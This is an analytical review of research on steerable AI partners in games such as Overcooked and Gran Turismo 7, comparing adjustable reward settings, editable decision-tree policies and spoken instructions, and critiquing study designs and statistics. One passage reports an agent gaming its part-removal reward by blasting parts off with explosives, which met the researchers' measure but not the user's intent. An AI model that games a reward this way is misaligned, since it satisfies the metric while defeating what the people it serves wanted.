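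Following a setting can make an agent perform worse at its task. In *Gran Turismo 7*, saving as much fuel or tyre as possible let the agent drive up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but added 2 to 3 seconds to each lap. Capobianco and colleagues let the user decide this trade-off by choosing any weight in the range.

The user can also change the settings in the middle of a fight. When the researchers switched from one weapon style to another, the agent took an average of 3.5 steps, or about 0.7 seconds, to follow. This worked even though the weights had never changed within an episode during training.

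More settings make training harder. If each weight has three possible values, the three weights in the kitchen allow 27 combinations, and 18 weights allow about 387 million. When Capobianco and colleagues drew all 18 weights independently, as McDonald and Gonzalez do with their three, performance dropped significantly. They got better results when, in 87% of the episodes, they gave only one style a nonzero weight. The agent still handled two requests at once fairly well. In 16 tests that combined a weapon or trap with an elemental effect, it mainly used the requested weapon or trap in 15 and the requested effect in 12.

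All of these results come from automated runs. The researchers set the weights themselves for 57,000 battles, and a script changed the style in their demonstration of live coaching. They say their techniques let an end user choose how the agent behaves, but they don't report a test with users. Their agents play in place of a person or race against other cars, so the results don't show what it's like to work beside such an agent.

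A test with people could well have found problems that a style score misses. In the part-removal styles, the agent earned its reward whether it detached a part or destroyed it. It learned to fire explosives that tore off several parts at once, a strategy Capobianco and colleagues call crude. The agent removed about twice as many parts as in other styles, so it followed the request by the researchers' measure, but a player who wanted the parts intact would disagree.

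### The designer chooses the behaviours

A person can set only what the designer thought of before training. In Coordination Ring, the two cooks have to agree on a direction round the loop, but none of the three weights in Behavior Shaping concerns direction. None concerns stepping aside either, although one participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues complained about partners who stayed stuck in the way.

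McDonald and Gonzalez accept this limit deliberately. Methods such as Any-Play discover distinct behaviours automatically, but the behaviours may not match anything people expect or can name. McDonald and Gonzalez think the designer has to specify the behaviours in advance, because people need to know what a setting will do before they can use it.

The designer then has to express each one as a reward, which is easy for "puts an onion in the pot" and much harder for "stays out of my way". If an agent earned a reward each time it stepped aside, it could collect more by stepping into your path first. Two methods avoid writing the reward by hand:

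- *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) uses demonstrations. For each play style, a neural network learns to tell the agent's actions from those of a demonstrator, and the agent earns more the better it passes for the demonstrator. An adjustable input scales the reward for each style.
- *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses comparisons. People judge which of two examples is better under given weights, and the method learns a separate reward for each objective from their answers.

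Either method could in principle teach a cook to stay out of the way without anyone having to define what that means. But someone still has to decide before training to make this a setting, and provide the examples or judgements for it. Adding a setting later requires more training, which a player can't do between rounds. McDonald and Gonzalez trained their cooks for 500 million time steps, and Sony's fighting agent took about three days to train.

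## What participants did when they were given the settings

McDonald and Gonzalez's second experiment compared three partners: one whose settings participants could choose, one whose settings they could only read, and one whose settings they never saw. All three used the same trained policy, so they differed only in their settings and in whether participants could see or choose them.

### Three versions of one agent

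McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 116 people, with an average age of about 41, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Participants received a base payment and a bonus for each dish delivered.

The agent still had three weights, but participants saw only two settings. "Onions in Pot" set the onion weight, and "Delivering Dishes" set the weights for plating and delivering together. Each setting could be Discourage (−1), Neutral (0) or Encourage (+1), giving nine combinations.

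- With the controllable partner, the participant chose both settings before the round. They stayed on screen and didn't change until the round was over.
- With the fixed partner, the program drew the settings at random for each participant and displayed them. They were the same in every round.
- With the hidden partner, the program also drew the settings at random and kept them the same, but didn't show them. It told participants that the partner's behaviour was unspecified.

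The random draws left out the combination that discourages both jobs, since an agent with those settings has little reason to cook.

After tutorials on the game, the agent and the settings, each participant played in two of the five standard kitchens. In each kitchen they played three rounds with each kind of partner, then chose one kind for a tenth round. After each round they rated, on the 21-step scale, how enjoyable, predictable and effective the partner had been. If they had seen its settings, they also rated how closely it had followed them.

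McDonald and Gonzalez expected people to prefer the controllable partner to the fixed one when scores were equal, and this preference to depend on whether the partner followed its settings. They also expected people to use the settings to make their partner more predictable.

### What the regressions compare

The analysis covers 2,083 rounds, nearly all of the 2,088 that 116 people playing 18 rounds each would produce. For each of the three ratings, McDonald and Gonzalez fitted a mixed-effects regression, which in simplified form is

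rating = b₀ + b_F · Fixed + b_C · Controllable + b_S · Score + (kitchen and settings) + uᵢ.

Fixed and Controllable each equal 1 in rounds with that partner and 0 otherwise, so b_F and b_C measure how much higher people rated those partners than the hidden one. b_S is the number of rating steps that go with one more dish. The last term, uᵢ, is participant i's baseline. The terms for kitchen and settings remove the average effect of, for example, a partner with both jobs on Encourage.

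A second set of regressions leaves out the hidden partner and compares the controllable partner with the fixed one over 1,388 rounds. It also includes perceived obedience, the participant's rating of how well the partner followed its settings.

| Difference in rating, in steps | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed partner compared with hidden | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
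| Controllable partner compared with hidden | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| Controllable partner compared with fixed, at equal perceived obedience | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| One more dish (first set of regressions) | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

### Seeing the settings and choosing them

People found the controllable partner more predictable than the hidden one mainly because they could see its settings. The controllable partner scored 2.09 steps higher than the hidden one. The fixed partner, which offered the same information without the choice, scored 1.76 steps higher, or 84% of that gain. In the direct comparison between the controllable and fixed partners, choosing the settings added 0.01 steps (95% confidence interval about −0.4 to 0.4), so a large effect is unlikely.

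For the other two ratings, choosing the settings mattered more than seeing them. Seeing them accounts for 25% of the controllable partner's gain in effectiveness and 13% of its gain in enjoyment, and neither contribution differs significantly from zero.

Participants enjoyed the controllable partner more than the fixed one. They should have enjoyed both equally if, as the informational account holds, people value control only because it tells them what the partner will do. They may also have valued having a partner that suited them better (the instrumental account) or the choice itself (the intrinsic account).

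The direct comparison probably understates what control adds, because it adjusts for how well people thought the partner followed its settings. In the first set of regressions, which does not make this adjustment, the controllable partner scored higher than the fixed one by 0.33 steps for predictability, 1.16 for effectiveness and 1.21 for enjoyment. These gaps may be larger because people thought a partner followed its settings better when they had chosen them. If so, the direct comparison counts part of the benefit of control as an effect of perceived obedience. Still, the 0.33-step gain in predictability is small compared with the 1.76 steps that came from seeing the settings.

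These results concern only perceived predictability, because participants never had to predict the agent's next move. In the lunar lander study, perceived predictability was a poor guide to actual predictability. The instructions may also have influenced the ratings, since a participant who has just read that a partner's behaviour is unspecified has a reason to call it unpredictable, whatever it then does.

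### How large the differences are

The controllable partner's advantage over the hidden one is clear but modest. The rating scale spans 20 steps, and the advantage is about 10% of that range for predictability, 8% for effectiveness and 7% for enjoyment. On a five-point scale, these differences would be about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 points.

These effects look more substantial when compared with the effect of the score. Having a controllable partner instead of a hidden one raised enjoyment about as much as 1.1 extra dishes. The equivalent was 1.2 dishes for effectiveness and 2.3 for predictability.

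An extra dish is a fairly large gain in this game. In their 2026 software demonstration, McDonald and Gonzalez report that two copies of a self-play agent playing together delivered about 7.5 dishes per round in Cramped Room, and human-agent teams delivered substantially fewer. If scores in the 2025 experiment were similar, one more dish would have raised a team's output by more than 13%.

These equivalents compare how much happier people were in rounds with control and in rounds with a higher score. Nobody had to choose between the two, so the equivalents don't show that anyone would give up a dish to have control.

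### When the partner ignores its settings

For both partners whose settings were visible, higher perceived obedience was associated with better ratings. The table shows how much each rating rose with each one-step increase in perceived obedience.

| Rating | Fixed partner | Controllable partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictable | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Effective | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Enjoyable | 0.57 | 0.73 |

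Obedience affected effectiveness and enjoyment about 30% more when participants had chosen the settings themselves. Who chose the settings made no difference for predictability.

In the regression for enjoyment, the controllable partner's advantage over an equally obedient fixed partner is 0.83 + 0.16x, where x is the number of steps by which perceived obedience is above average. The advantage is 1.6 steps at x = 5 and almost zero at x = −5. By this estimate, having control over a partner that seems to ignore you is no more enjoyable than having no control.

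McDonald and Gonzalez conclude that people mind deviations more when they specified the behaviour themselves. That is plausible, and it fits Srivastava and colleagues' finding that people disliked an agent that followed advice only 60% of the time. But the result could also be due to the fixed partner's settings being random. If a fixed partner is set to Discourage for onions and you want help with the onions, its obedience to that setting is unhelpful. A controllable partner's obedience gives you what you asked for, so you should value it more even if you don't care who chose the settings.

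Participants' obedience ratings are also a weak measure of what the agent did. People who enjoyed a round may have given high marks on every question. That would inflate all six numbers in the table, though it wouldn't obviously make obedience matter more with the controllable partner. An objective measure could have been taken from the game, such as the number of onions and dishes the agent handled under each setting.

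Such a count might show that some apparent disobedience came from the method itself, because a setting changes the agent's incentives without forbidding anything. If you choose Encourage for onions and Discourage for deliveries, an agent that plates and serves a soup gets the shared reward of 1 but loses 1 for each of those two actions, for a total of −1. It does better if you serve the soup. But if you are slow, serving it frees the pot for three more onions worth 3, so making a whole soup alone still earns the agent 1 + 3 − 1 − 1 = 2. An agent that has learned this well will sometimes deliver, and will seem to you to have ignored its settings.

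### The partner for the tenth round

In the tenth round, participants had to play with the partner they picked and earned a bonus for the dishes, so their choice could affect their pay. Each of the 116 participants made this choice in two kitchens, for a total of 232 choices.

McDonald and Gonzalez analysed participants' choices with the three-option extension of the Bradley-Terry model, adjusting for the kitchen, the fixed settings and the participant's scores with each partner. In every kitchen, the model predicts that participants choose the controllable partner more than half the time, compared with a third if they chose at random.

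This clear preference supports the ratings. McDonald and Gonzalez write that users "overwhelmingly" preferred partners they could control, a stronger word than the "majority" they use when describing the result.

The choice is a poor test of whether people value control for its own sake, because choosing the controllable partner meant only a couple of extra clicks. Anyone who liked the fixed partner had seen its settings and could enter the same ones. Adjusting for past scores doesn't solve this. A participant's three rounds with the controllable partner may include experiments that went badly, while in the tenth round they could go straight to the settings that had worked best. Even someone who cared only about the bonus would have good reason to choose the controllable partner.

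The study would have been more informative if participants had had to pay for the settings, for example by giving up the bonus for one dish. Bartling, Fehr and Herz similarly measured how much better a gamble had to be before people would hand over a decision.

### The settings people chose

McDonald and Gonzalez also looked at which settings people chose for the tenth round, and compared these with the average score for each combination.

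| Kitchen | Most popular settings | Comparison with other settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring | Encourage one job and discourage the other | Others scored as well or better |
| Counter Circuit | Divided between two: encourage onions and discourage deliveries, or encourage both | Neither had the best average score |
| Forced Coordination | Encourage both, by a vast majority | The agent has to do both jobs here |

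McDonald and Gonzalez read participants' choices as some indication that people value predictability over results. They argue that people who wanted only the highest score would choose the settings with the highest average, but in three kitchens many chose a split setting, with one job on Encourage and the other on Discourage. An agent with a split setting will mostly stick to the encouraged job, so its actions are more predictable (lower in entropy) than those of an agent that does both.

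The evidence that people sacrificed anything is weak. Where the split settings scored as well as the others, people who chose them gave up nothing. Participants also didn't know each setting's average score. They had three controllable rounds per kitchen, so they could try at most three of the nine combinations, and the score in a single round also depended on luck and their own mistakes. Someone who cared only about the number of dishes could easily have missed the best setting.

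The averages are also uncertain. There are 45 of them, one for each of the nine combinations of settings in each of the five kitchens. If they used all 2,083 rounds, spread evenly, each would be based on about 46 rounds, many of them played by the same few people. The popularity of each setting is based on even less data, because only about 46 people played in each kitchen and only those who picked the controllable partner chose settings for the tenth round.

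An agent can also be predictable without having low entropy, if it varies its actions by a clear rule. McDonald and Gonzalez could have reported whether participants rated partners with split settings as more predictable, since their regressions already include terms for the settings. They didn't, so it's hard to know whether split settings gave people the predictability they supposedly wanted.

### Predictability or a job of one's own

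A split setting also determines who does what, so people may have chosen one to divide the work. If the agent fills the pots and you serve, neither of you has to keep checking on the other, and you won't both fetch a dish for the same soup.

The two readings overlap, since a partner with one job is also easier to predict, but they differ on whether it matters which job that is. An agent that only fills pots is about as predictable as one that only serves, so a person who just wants predictability should be happy with either. A person who wants a particular job should encourage the partner to do the other one. In Counter Circuit, the popular split setting gave the onions to the agent and the dishes to the person, and the reverse was not among the two favourites.

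In Forced Coordination, the person can only hand over supplies, so the obvious division of labour is for the agent to do all the cooking and serving. Nearly everyone chose the settings for that. These choices fit the division-of-labour explanation better than the predictability one, and McDonald and Gonzalez say they see no direct support for their hypothesis there.

The 2026 demonstration in Cramped Room, where the partner had no settings, gives some independent evidence. McDonald and Gonzalez note that the people who took over a growing share of the deliveries, without any gain in score, seemed more inclined to deliver dishes than to put onions in the pot.

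Participants may have learned even though their score stayed flat. In the same kitchen, 18 pairs of people without an agent improved steadily. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent's skill masked the person's progress because the agent could do most of the task alone. If people were getting faster, they may also have reached the finished soup before the agent more often, even if they had no particular wish to deliver it. The pay of 3 cents per dish delivered could have encouraged them too, since a person might feel that a dish counts more if they carry it to the counter themselves.

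The participants may not have thought of their partner as an AI. Before the game, the researchers showed them a simulated waiting room, as if they were waiting for another player, and afterwards asked them whether the partner had been a person or an AI. A participant who always delivers also leaves the agent with little to do except fetch onions, so a wish for a predictable partner could have produced the same trend. The trend is weak evidence that participants preferred to deliver, but it is consistent with the choices in Counter Circuit.

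People may also want a partner that leaves them enough to do. Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred collaborative agents that were more considerate of human actions to agents that purely maximised performance. They also found evidence that inequality aversion, a dislike of unequal shares, drives some of these choices, and suggested that people want agents that let them contribute meaningfully to the team. That would explain why people in the cooking game often set a job to Discourage, since a partner encouraged to do both jobs works hard but may leave them with little to do.

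Overall, the division of labour explains the chosen settings better than predictability does, because it accounts for Forced Coordination and the preferred direction in Counter Circuit. Predictability may still be part of the attraction. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), another study with the cooking game, asked participants after each round whether the agent was consistent in its actions and, separately, whether it frequently got in their way. Asking both questions about each setting could show whether people who chose a split setting got a more consistent partner or only one that got in their way less often.

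### A random partner as the baseline

The fixed partner's settings were drawn at random from eight combinations. If each combination was equally likely, only about one participant in eight (14 or 15 of the 116) got the one they liked best. For everyone else, the experiment compared a partner they had set up themselves with one set up by chance.

The regressions partly correct for this by removing the average effect of the settings, but they can't account for how well a setting suits a particular person. A beginner who wants to serve soups undisturbed and an expert who wants to run the whole kitchen will have different opinions of the same partner, and only the controllable partner can be adjusted to suit each of them.

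The problem is worst in Forced Coordination. With the rewards from Behavior Shaping, an agent that fills the pot, plates the soup and delivers it gets the following for each soup:

| Onions | Deliveries | The agent's reward per soup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage | Encourage | 1 − 3 + 2 = 0 |
| Discourage | Neutral | 1 − 3 + 0 = −2 |
| Neutral | Discourage | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 |

So under three of the eight combinations, the agent has nothing to gain from making a soup, and in this kitchen the person can't make one without it. Hardly anyone would choose such a partner. The regressions adjust for the low score, but working with an agent that won't cook is probably annoying for other reasons too, which would make control look better than it is.

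McDonald and Gonzalez could have separated the instrumental account from the intrinsic one by asking everyone for their preferred settings at the start of a kitchen. In some later rounds, the program could have shown exactly those settings as assigned and unchangeable.

McDonald and Gonzalez also don't report the order in which participants met the three kinds of partner. If the controllable partner usually came last, people would have had more practice by then and might have found any agent easier to predict. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which also tested agents with people in a version of Overcooked, avoided this problem by randomising the order.

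### Short rounds, small stakes and a preprint

Each game in the same study lasted four minutes, partly to reduce randomness in the results. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* notes that many earlier studies used games of a minute or less. McDonald and Gonzalez's rounds are short but not unusual. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* likewise recruited its 73 participants online and gave them a single short round with each agent.

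Short rounds probably exaggerate the value of seeing the settings. After three rounds with a partner, people can't have learned much about its habits, so a label describing those habits is useful. After a few hours with the same fixed partner, the label might add nothing. The value of choosing the settings could rise or fall over time, since people would get better at using them but might also stop caring about them.

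The stakes were small too. If a dish was worth about the 3 cents that McDonald and Gonzalez paid in 2026, a participant who gave one up for a more agreeable partner lost about 3 cents. Even a clear sacrifice of that size would be weak evidence of what people would choose in a workplace where output matters.

Online workers don't always pay attention. In the 2026 demonstration, the researchers excluded 6 of the 29 people who had played with the agent because they were almost completely inactive or had left the web page for most of a round. Careless answers mostly add noise, which tends to hide differences between partners. Attentive participants may be the bigger concern. A panel of settings and a question about obedience make it fairly obvious what the researchers are interested in, so some people may have rated the controllable partner higher to please them.

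Other researchers also still need to repeat the experiment. The *Chase McDonald* entry in the bibliographic database csauthors.net lists the paper only as a preprint from March 2025, so it may not have passed peer review. The 2026 paper by the same two researchers uses the cooking game again, but its AI partner has no settings for participants to choose.

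## Editing an agent's rules and instructing it during a task

Participants in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment could choose among nine versions of their partner, but they couldn't ask for one that, for example, fetched a dish only when the soup was nearly ready. People can specify behavior in that much detail if they can rewrite the partner's rules between games or tell it what to do during a game.

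### A partner in the form of a decision tree

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied letting people rewrite an agent's rules in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*. They start with an example of what can go wrong when people can't. In Coordination Ring, two cooks can save steps by passing ingredients across the middle counter. When a person tried this with an agent released by Carroll and colleagues, the agent froze for about 80% of the rest of the game and the team scored 0. When the person gave in and worked separately, circling clockwise like the agent, the team scored 40. This is a demonstration rather than an experiment, but it shows how little a person can do with a partner that has learned only one way of working.

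Paleja and colleagues gave people a partner whose policy is a small decision tree. The agent starts at the top with a yes-or-no question about the kitchen, such as whether the pot is full. The questions use 13 yes-or-no facts about the pots, the counters and what each cook is holding. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which lists possible actions with a probability for each. The agent picks one at random using those probabilities. The actions are whole jobs, such as "get an onion", and a route planner works out the individual steps.

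Reinforcement learning improves a policy by small adjustments, and a small adjustment to a yes-or-no question usually changes none of its answers. The training therefore uses a soft version of each question,

yᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(wᵢ · x − bᵢ))),

where x lists the 13 facts as zeros and ones, wᵢ holds their weights, bᵢ is a threshold and α sets how sharp the answer is. If the weighted sum exceeds the threshold by 2 and α is 1, the answer is 0.88. To act, the agent uses only one fact per question and rounds the answer to yes or no. To learn, it adjusts the weights as if the answer had stayed soft. So the agent always plays as a tree that a person could read, but the training can still tell which adjustments help.

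Large trees learn better than small ones but are much harder to read. Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves, with a second learning agent standing in for the person, and pruned them afterwards. The pruning program works down from the top of the tree and keeps track of what the earlier answers imply. If an earlier answer shows that the pot is full, a later question about the same pot can have only one answer, and the program removes the branch for the other answer. The agent could never have reached the removed branches, so its behaviour stays the same.

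In the experiment's two kitchens, pruning left trees with two and three leaves. The smaller tree is a single question with two lists of actions, which is easy to read but a very crude policy. It also doesn't tell you exactly what the partner will do next, because a leaf can list several actions, and the partner picks among them by chance. Trees without this randomness would be easier to understand, but they performed worse in training.

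Between games, a participant could add or remove questions, change which fact a question asked about, and change the actions at a leaf or their probabilities. The tree could be up to four questions deep, with at most 16 leaves, and there was no time limit.

### Five groups and two kitchens

The experiment had 50 participants, ten for each kind of partner.

| Partner | What happened between games |
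| --- | --- |
| Editable tree | The participant could rewrite the tree |
| Self-adjusting tree | The agent trained for five minutes with a model of the participant's play, kept the result if it was better, and showed its tree |
| Visible tree | The participant looked at the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | The participant saw nothing of the tree, which never changed |
| Neural network | The participant saw nothing of the policy, which never changed |

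All four trees started from the same policy. The neural network had trained by Fictitious Co-Play, with a population of 96 practice partners.

Every participant played four games in each of two kitchens, and the researchers asked them to aim for the highest score in the fourth. One kitchen was Forced Coordination, and the other was a new one called Optional Collaboration, where the cooks can work separately or pass each other onions and tomatoes. A dish that mixes both ingredients earns 50 points instead of 30. The researchers wrote two simple strategies by hand to measure how much cooperation helped. A pair of cooks following these strategies scored 306 when they worked separately and 408 when they shared ingredients.

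| | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tree's score with its training partner, before the experiment | 315 | 171 |
| Neural network's score with its training partner | 403 | 295 |
| People's best scores: editable tree against the other trees | No significant difference | Higher than all three |
| People's best scores: neural network against the editable tree | Higher | No significant difference |
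| Significant improvement over the four games | None | Editable and self-adjusting trees |

### What editing achieved

Editing helped in Optional Collaboration, but the comparison of best scores probably overstates the benefit. People who try several versions of a partner may get one high score by chance, even if they can't tell a good edit from a bad one. Scores in the fourth game are a better test. Editors scored significantly higher in that game than people with a visible tree, but not significantly higher than people with a hidden or self-adjusting one. Still, editors improved over the four games (p < 0.01) while people with unchanging partners did not, so practice alone is an unlikely explanation.

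In Forced Coordination, editing may have done harm on average. Paleja and colleagues report that the neural network outperformed all four trees, and that its advantage was most significant over the editable one (p < 0.001). The groups were the same size, so this suggests that the editors' best scores ranked lowest. But in the third and fourth games, several editors scored higher than anyone with the neural network. Editing evidently made some people's partners much better and others worse.

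Merely seeing the tree did not measurably improve scores. A tree with two or three leaves doesn't contain much to learn, and with ten people in each group, only a large difference would have been detectable. The result doesn't contradict McDonald and Gonzalez, whose participants rated a partner as more predictable when they could see its settings, because they measured perceived predictability rather than score.

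Nobody came close to 408 in Optional Collaboration. The neural network scored 295, about as well as two scripted cooks working separately. Paleja and colleagues suspect it did no better because a third of its practice partners made random moves, so it had to learn to manage alone. In experiments by Strouse and colleagues, practicing with unskilled partners accounted for much of the agent's ability to play well with strangers, so the same training may make an agent robust and also discourage it from cooperating closely. The people who edited the tree didn't find the cooperative strategy either. They had only three chances to change the tree before the last game, and the strategy may not fit well into 16 leaves.

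### Separating the edits from a weak start

The neural network and the editable tree differ in how well they played to begin with, whether people could see their rules and whether people could change them, so we can't conclude from these scores that people do better with an opaque partner than with one they can edit. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker starting policy is a confound.

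The fair comparison is between the editable tree and the visible one, which had the same starting policy and display. Editing helped in Optional Collaboration but not in Forced Coordination. The benefit may depend on the weak starting policy. The tree for Optional Collaboration scored 171 with its training partner, far below the 306 of two cooks working separately, so even a beginner could find something to fix. Someone editing a policy that already plays well has less to improve and is more likely to make it worse. An experiment with an editable tree as good as the neural network would settle this, but such trees are hard to train.

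The ratings raise the same problem. In Optional Collaboration, participants found the editable tree more fluent to work with than the hidden and self-adjusting trees, and no rating differed significantly between the editable tree and the neural network. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the neural network scored clearly higher than the editable tree, but no rating differed significantly between any of the partners. Being able to edit a partner may make up for a lower score, but the questionnaire may also have been too blunt, or the groups too small, to detect any differences.

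The editor suited some people far better than others. Its usability score averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and some participants rated it above 75 while others rated it below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people familiar with decision trees improved more over the four games and scored higher in the last one. The analysis of the last game covered all five groups, including people who never saw a tree, so familiarity with trees may partly reflect general technical skill. Most participants were engineering students, so other people would probably find the editor harder to use.

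### Giving orders in a running kitchen

People don't need to understand trees to tell a partner what they want. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a partner for a version of Overcooked that people can instruct by speaking during play or by pausing to type. The cooks act about three times a second, which is too fast for a large language model to choose every move. So a large model (GPT-3.5) interprets the instruction, a smaller and faster one (Llama 2) picks the next job, and a script carries it out.

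The researchers tested whether the agent followed ten instructions of each of three kinds: quantities ("chop 3 tomatoes"), hints ("the soup order is about to timeout") and references to something said earlier ("one more"). The agent passed if it succeeded in at least three of five attempts within a minute. Sixty people then played with this agent and two reduced versions of it. The last column averages their scores over four kitchens.

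| Agent | Delay before choosing a job | Quantities passed | Hints passed | References passed | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both models | 1.1 seconds | 10 | 9 | 7 | 116 |
| Small model only | 2.3 seconds | 6 | 6 | 3 | 81 |
| Large model only | 4.2 seconds | 4 | 6 | 7 | 69 |

Participants preferred the full agent to both others. They also preferred the small model alone to the large model alone, although the small model was worse at understanding what "one more" meant. In this game, a partner's speed seems to matter more than understanding every instruction, though the quicker agent also scored more. These are 2023 models, so the exact delays and pass rates are out of date.

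The version without the large model sometimes kept making a soup that a person had asked for, even after the order for it had gone. Whatever model it uses, an agent has to recognise when it has done enough to satisfy an instruction. The full agent checks its progress and gives less weight to how much each job helps the score until it judges the instruction complete, then raises that weight again.

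### The cost of talking

All three of those agents took orders, so the study can't show whether people benefit from being able to give them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in a kitchen where a person and a language-model agent make burgers to order. They divided 68 people into four groups according to who could send messages. A person sent one by clicking a button such as "We need bread", and the agent wrote up to ten words. The groups' average best scores were:

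- 179 when nobody could send messages
- 172 when only the person could
- 169 when only the agent could
- 164 when both could.

The top and bottom groups differ by about one burger. Most people who could send messages sent fewer than one per game, and they said that sending them added to their workload. Since they sent so few, sending can't have taken much time, and reading the agent's messages may have been the greater distraction. Most participants said they paid more attention to what the agent did than to what it wrote, although those who read its messages said they avoided duplicating its work.

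People were steering with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message, so speech might have been less of a burden. But the messages on the buttons were also of little use, because everyone could see which orders were waiting, and an agent that already makes reasonable choices doesn't need a message saying that the team needs bread.

Instructions are more useful when the partner can't guess what you want. In *F.A.C.U.L*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a companion for a commercial shooting game, where players usually command their teammates with hotkeys such as "attack" or "retreat". A hotkey doesn't specify what to attack or where to retreat to, but a spoken order can, as in "take cover behind that tree". A partner might also guess wrong because players have their own goals. *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) surveyed players of the team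 game Honor of Kings, who wanted highlight moments and a high personal score as well as a win. The paper's agents learn in training to support such goals without waiting for orders.

In *Adaptive Command* (2025), people gave spoken instructions that adjusted an agent's policy in the strategy game StarCraft II. Novices and intermediate players rated the agent highly for following instructions, while experts rated it lower. Experts may give more precise instructions or notice more of the agent's mistakes.

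An agent that needs no instructions can leave a player with nothing to do. In *What Can I Do for You*, Zhang, Zhao and Simeone (2026) had 24 people play a virtual-reality puzzle in four ways: alone, giving a companion spoken commands, discussing a plan with it, and watching it solve the puzzle. Watching was the least work, but it reduced enjoyment and the sense of autonomy. In a pilot test, the companion carried out 46 of 48 commands correctly at the first attempt, with a delay of one to three seconds. But it had only two actions, walking to a stone and pushing it, so this result is weak evidence of how accurate it would be in a busier task. The drop in enjoyment isn't clear evidence that people value control, because those who watched neither solved the puzzle nor directed the companion.

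### Steerability in coding agents

Programmers now instruct agents that write software, and there too the person may want to change course halfway. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on coding agents, argue that research has concentrated on what these agents can do alone. They define steerability as an agent's ability to expose and respond to human control signals while it works. A control point is a moment when the person can redirect the agent, for example when it has to choose between two designs. Their measure is

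S = E[sim(τ′, τ*)],

where τ′ is what the agent does after an intervention, τ* is what it would do if it had responded as intended, and sim scores how similar the two are. E takes the average over interventions. If an agent responds perfectly to two interventions, half-follows a third and ignores a fourth, its steerability is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

This resembles changing a setting to see whether the behaviour follows, but the measure has two weaknesses. An agent can often obey in more than one way, and it can score lower if the way it chooses differs from τ*. The measure also doesn't reward an agent for offering more control points, so a partner that lets you choose once, before the round, and then obeys perfectly would score 1. Wang and colleagues suggest a separate check that compares an agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration.

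They treat verification separately and measure it by how often a person's judgement of the agent's work is correct. Applying this measure to obedience would show how accurate the obedience ratings in McDonald and Gonzalez's experiment were. An agent can obey well and still be hard to check, as when a programmer asks for a small fix and gets a long patch that contains the fix along with many other changes.

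### Settings, edits and instructions compared

No experiment has compared the three ways of steering a partner directly, but the studies show fairly clearly where each is strong.

| | Settings | Edits to a tree | Instructions in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When you steer | Before a round | Between games | At any moment |
| Effort | Two choices | Understanding the rules and rewriting them | A few words each time, while you are busy |
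| Precision | Nine versions of the partner | Up to 16 situations, with chosen actions for each | Whatever you can say, if the agent understands it and has an action for it |
| How to check obedience | Watch for a while | Read the tree | Watch what the agent does next |

The settings in Behavior Shaping take the least effort to use, because the agent has already learned in training how to play with each combination, but they give much less precise control than an editor. If each of the 15 questions in a full tree can use any of 13 facts except those used in the questions above it, there are about 2.7 quadrillion ways to arrange the questions, before choosing any actions. Most would make terrible partners, and nothing in the editor stops you from building one. Forced Coordination shows that this is a problem in practice.

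Obedience is hardest to check with settings. If a partner delivers a soup despite being set to Discourage, it may have ignored you, or it may still have gained by delivering. With a tree, the screen shows exactly the rules the agent follows, but you still have to check that they mean what you intended. For example, a rule to fetch a dish whenever the soup is ready will send the partner for a dish even if you are already holding one. Chance can also look like disobedience. If a leaf gives an action a probability of 80%, the partner will do something else one time in five.

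How easily you can check whether an agent has followed an instruction depends on what you ask for. If you ask for three chopped tomatoes, you can count them. "Leave the deliveries to me" is much harder to check, because a partner that hasn't delivered for 20 seconds may have had nothing to deliver. A spoken "OK" confirms only that the agent has answered. In the study by Liu and colleagues, people judged that the quickest agent's messages matched its actions best.

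These differences suggest using settings for a rough division of labour, edits for tasks repeated often enough to justify the effort, and instructions for exceptions. The methods could also be combined. Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people describe and program trees in ordinary language, which would help those who have never seen one. The language model in Zhang and colleagues' burger kitchen can already do part of this. It can respond to a message by writing a short rule that pairs a condition with a job, such as putting out a fire if there is one. Showing players that rule would let them catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but it would also give them more to read while they cook.

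## Complementarity: the team's results and the person's experience

Settings, edits and instructions can give people a partner they like better, whether or not the team scores higher. Researchers usually judge a human-AI team by complementarity, which measures only the team's results, so it leaves out how pleasant the partner is to work with. McDonald and Gonzalez want to widen the term to include the person's experience.

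### Better than either alone

In the usual sense, a team is complementary if it does better than the human alone and better than the AI alone. If T, H and A are the results of the team, the human and the AI, the gain is

T − max(H, A),

and the team is complementary when this is positive. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call this synergy. They distinguish it from augmentation, T − H, for which the team only has to beat the human.

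Two of their examples show how much the measures can differ. In experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, people classified items while seeing an AI's prediction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over the human | Gain over the better of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |

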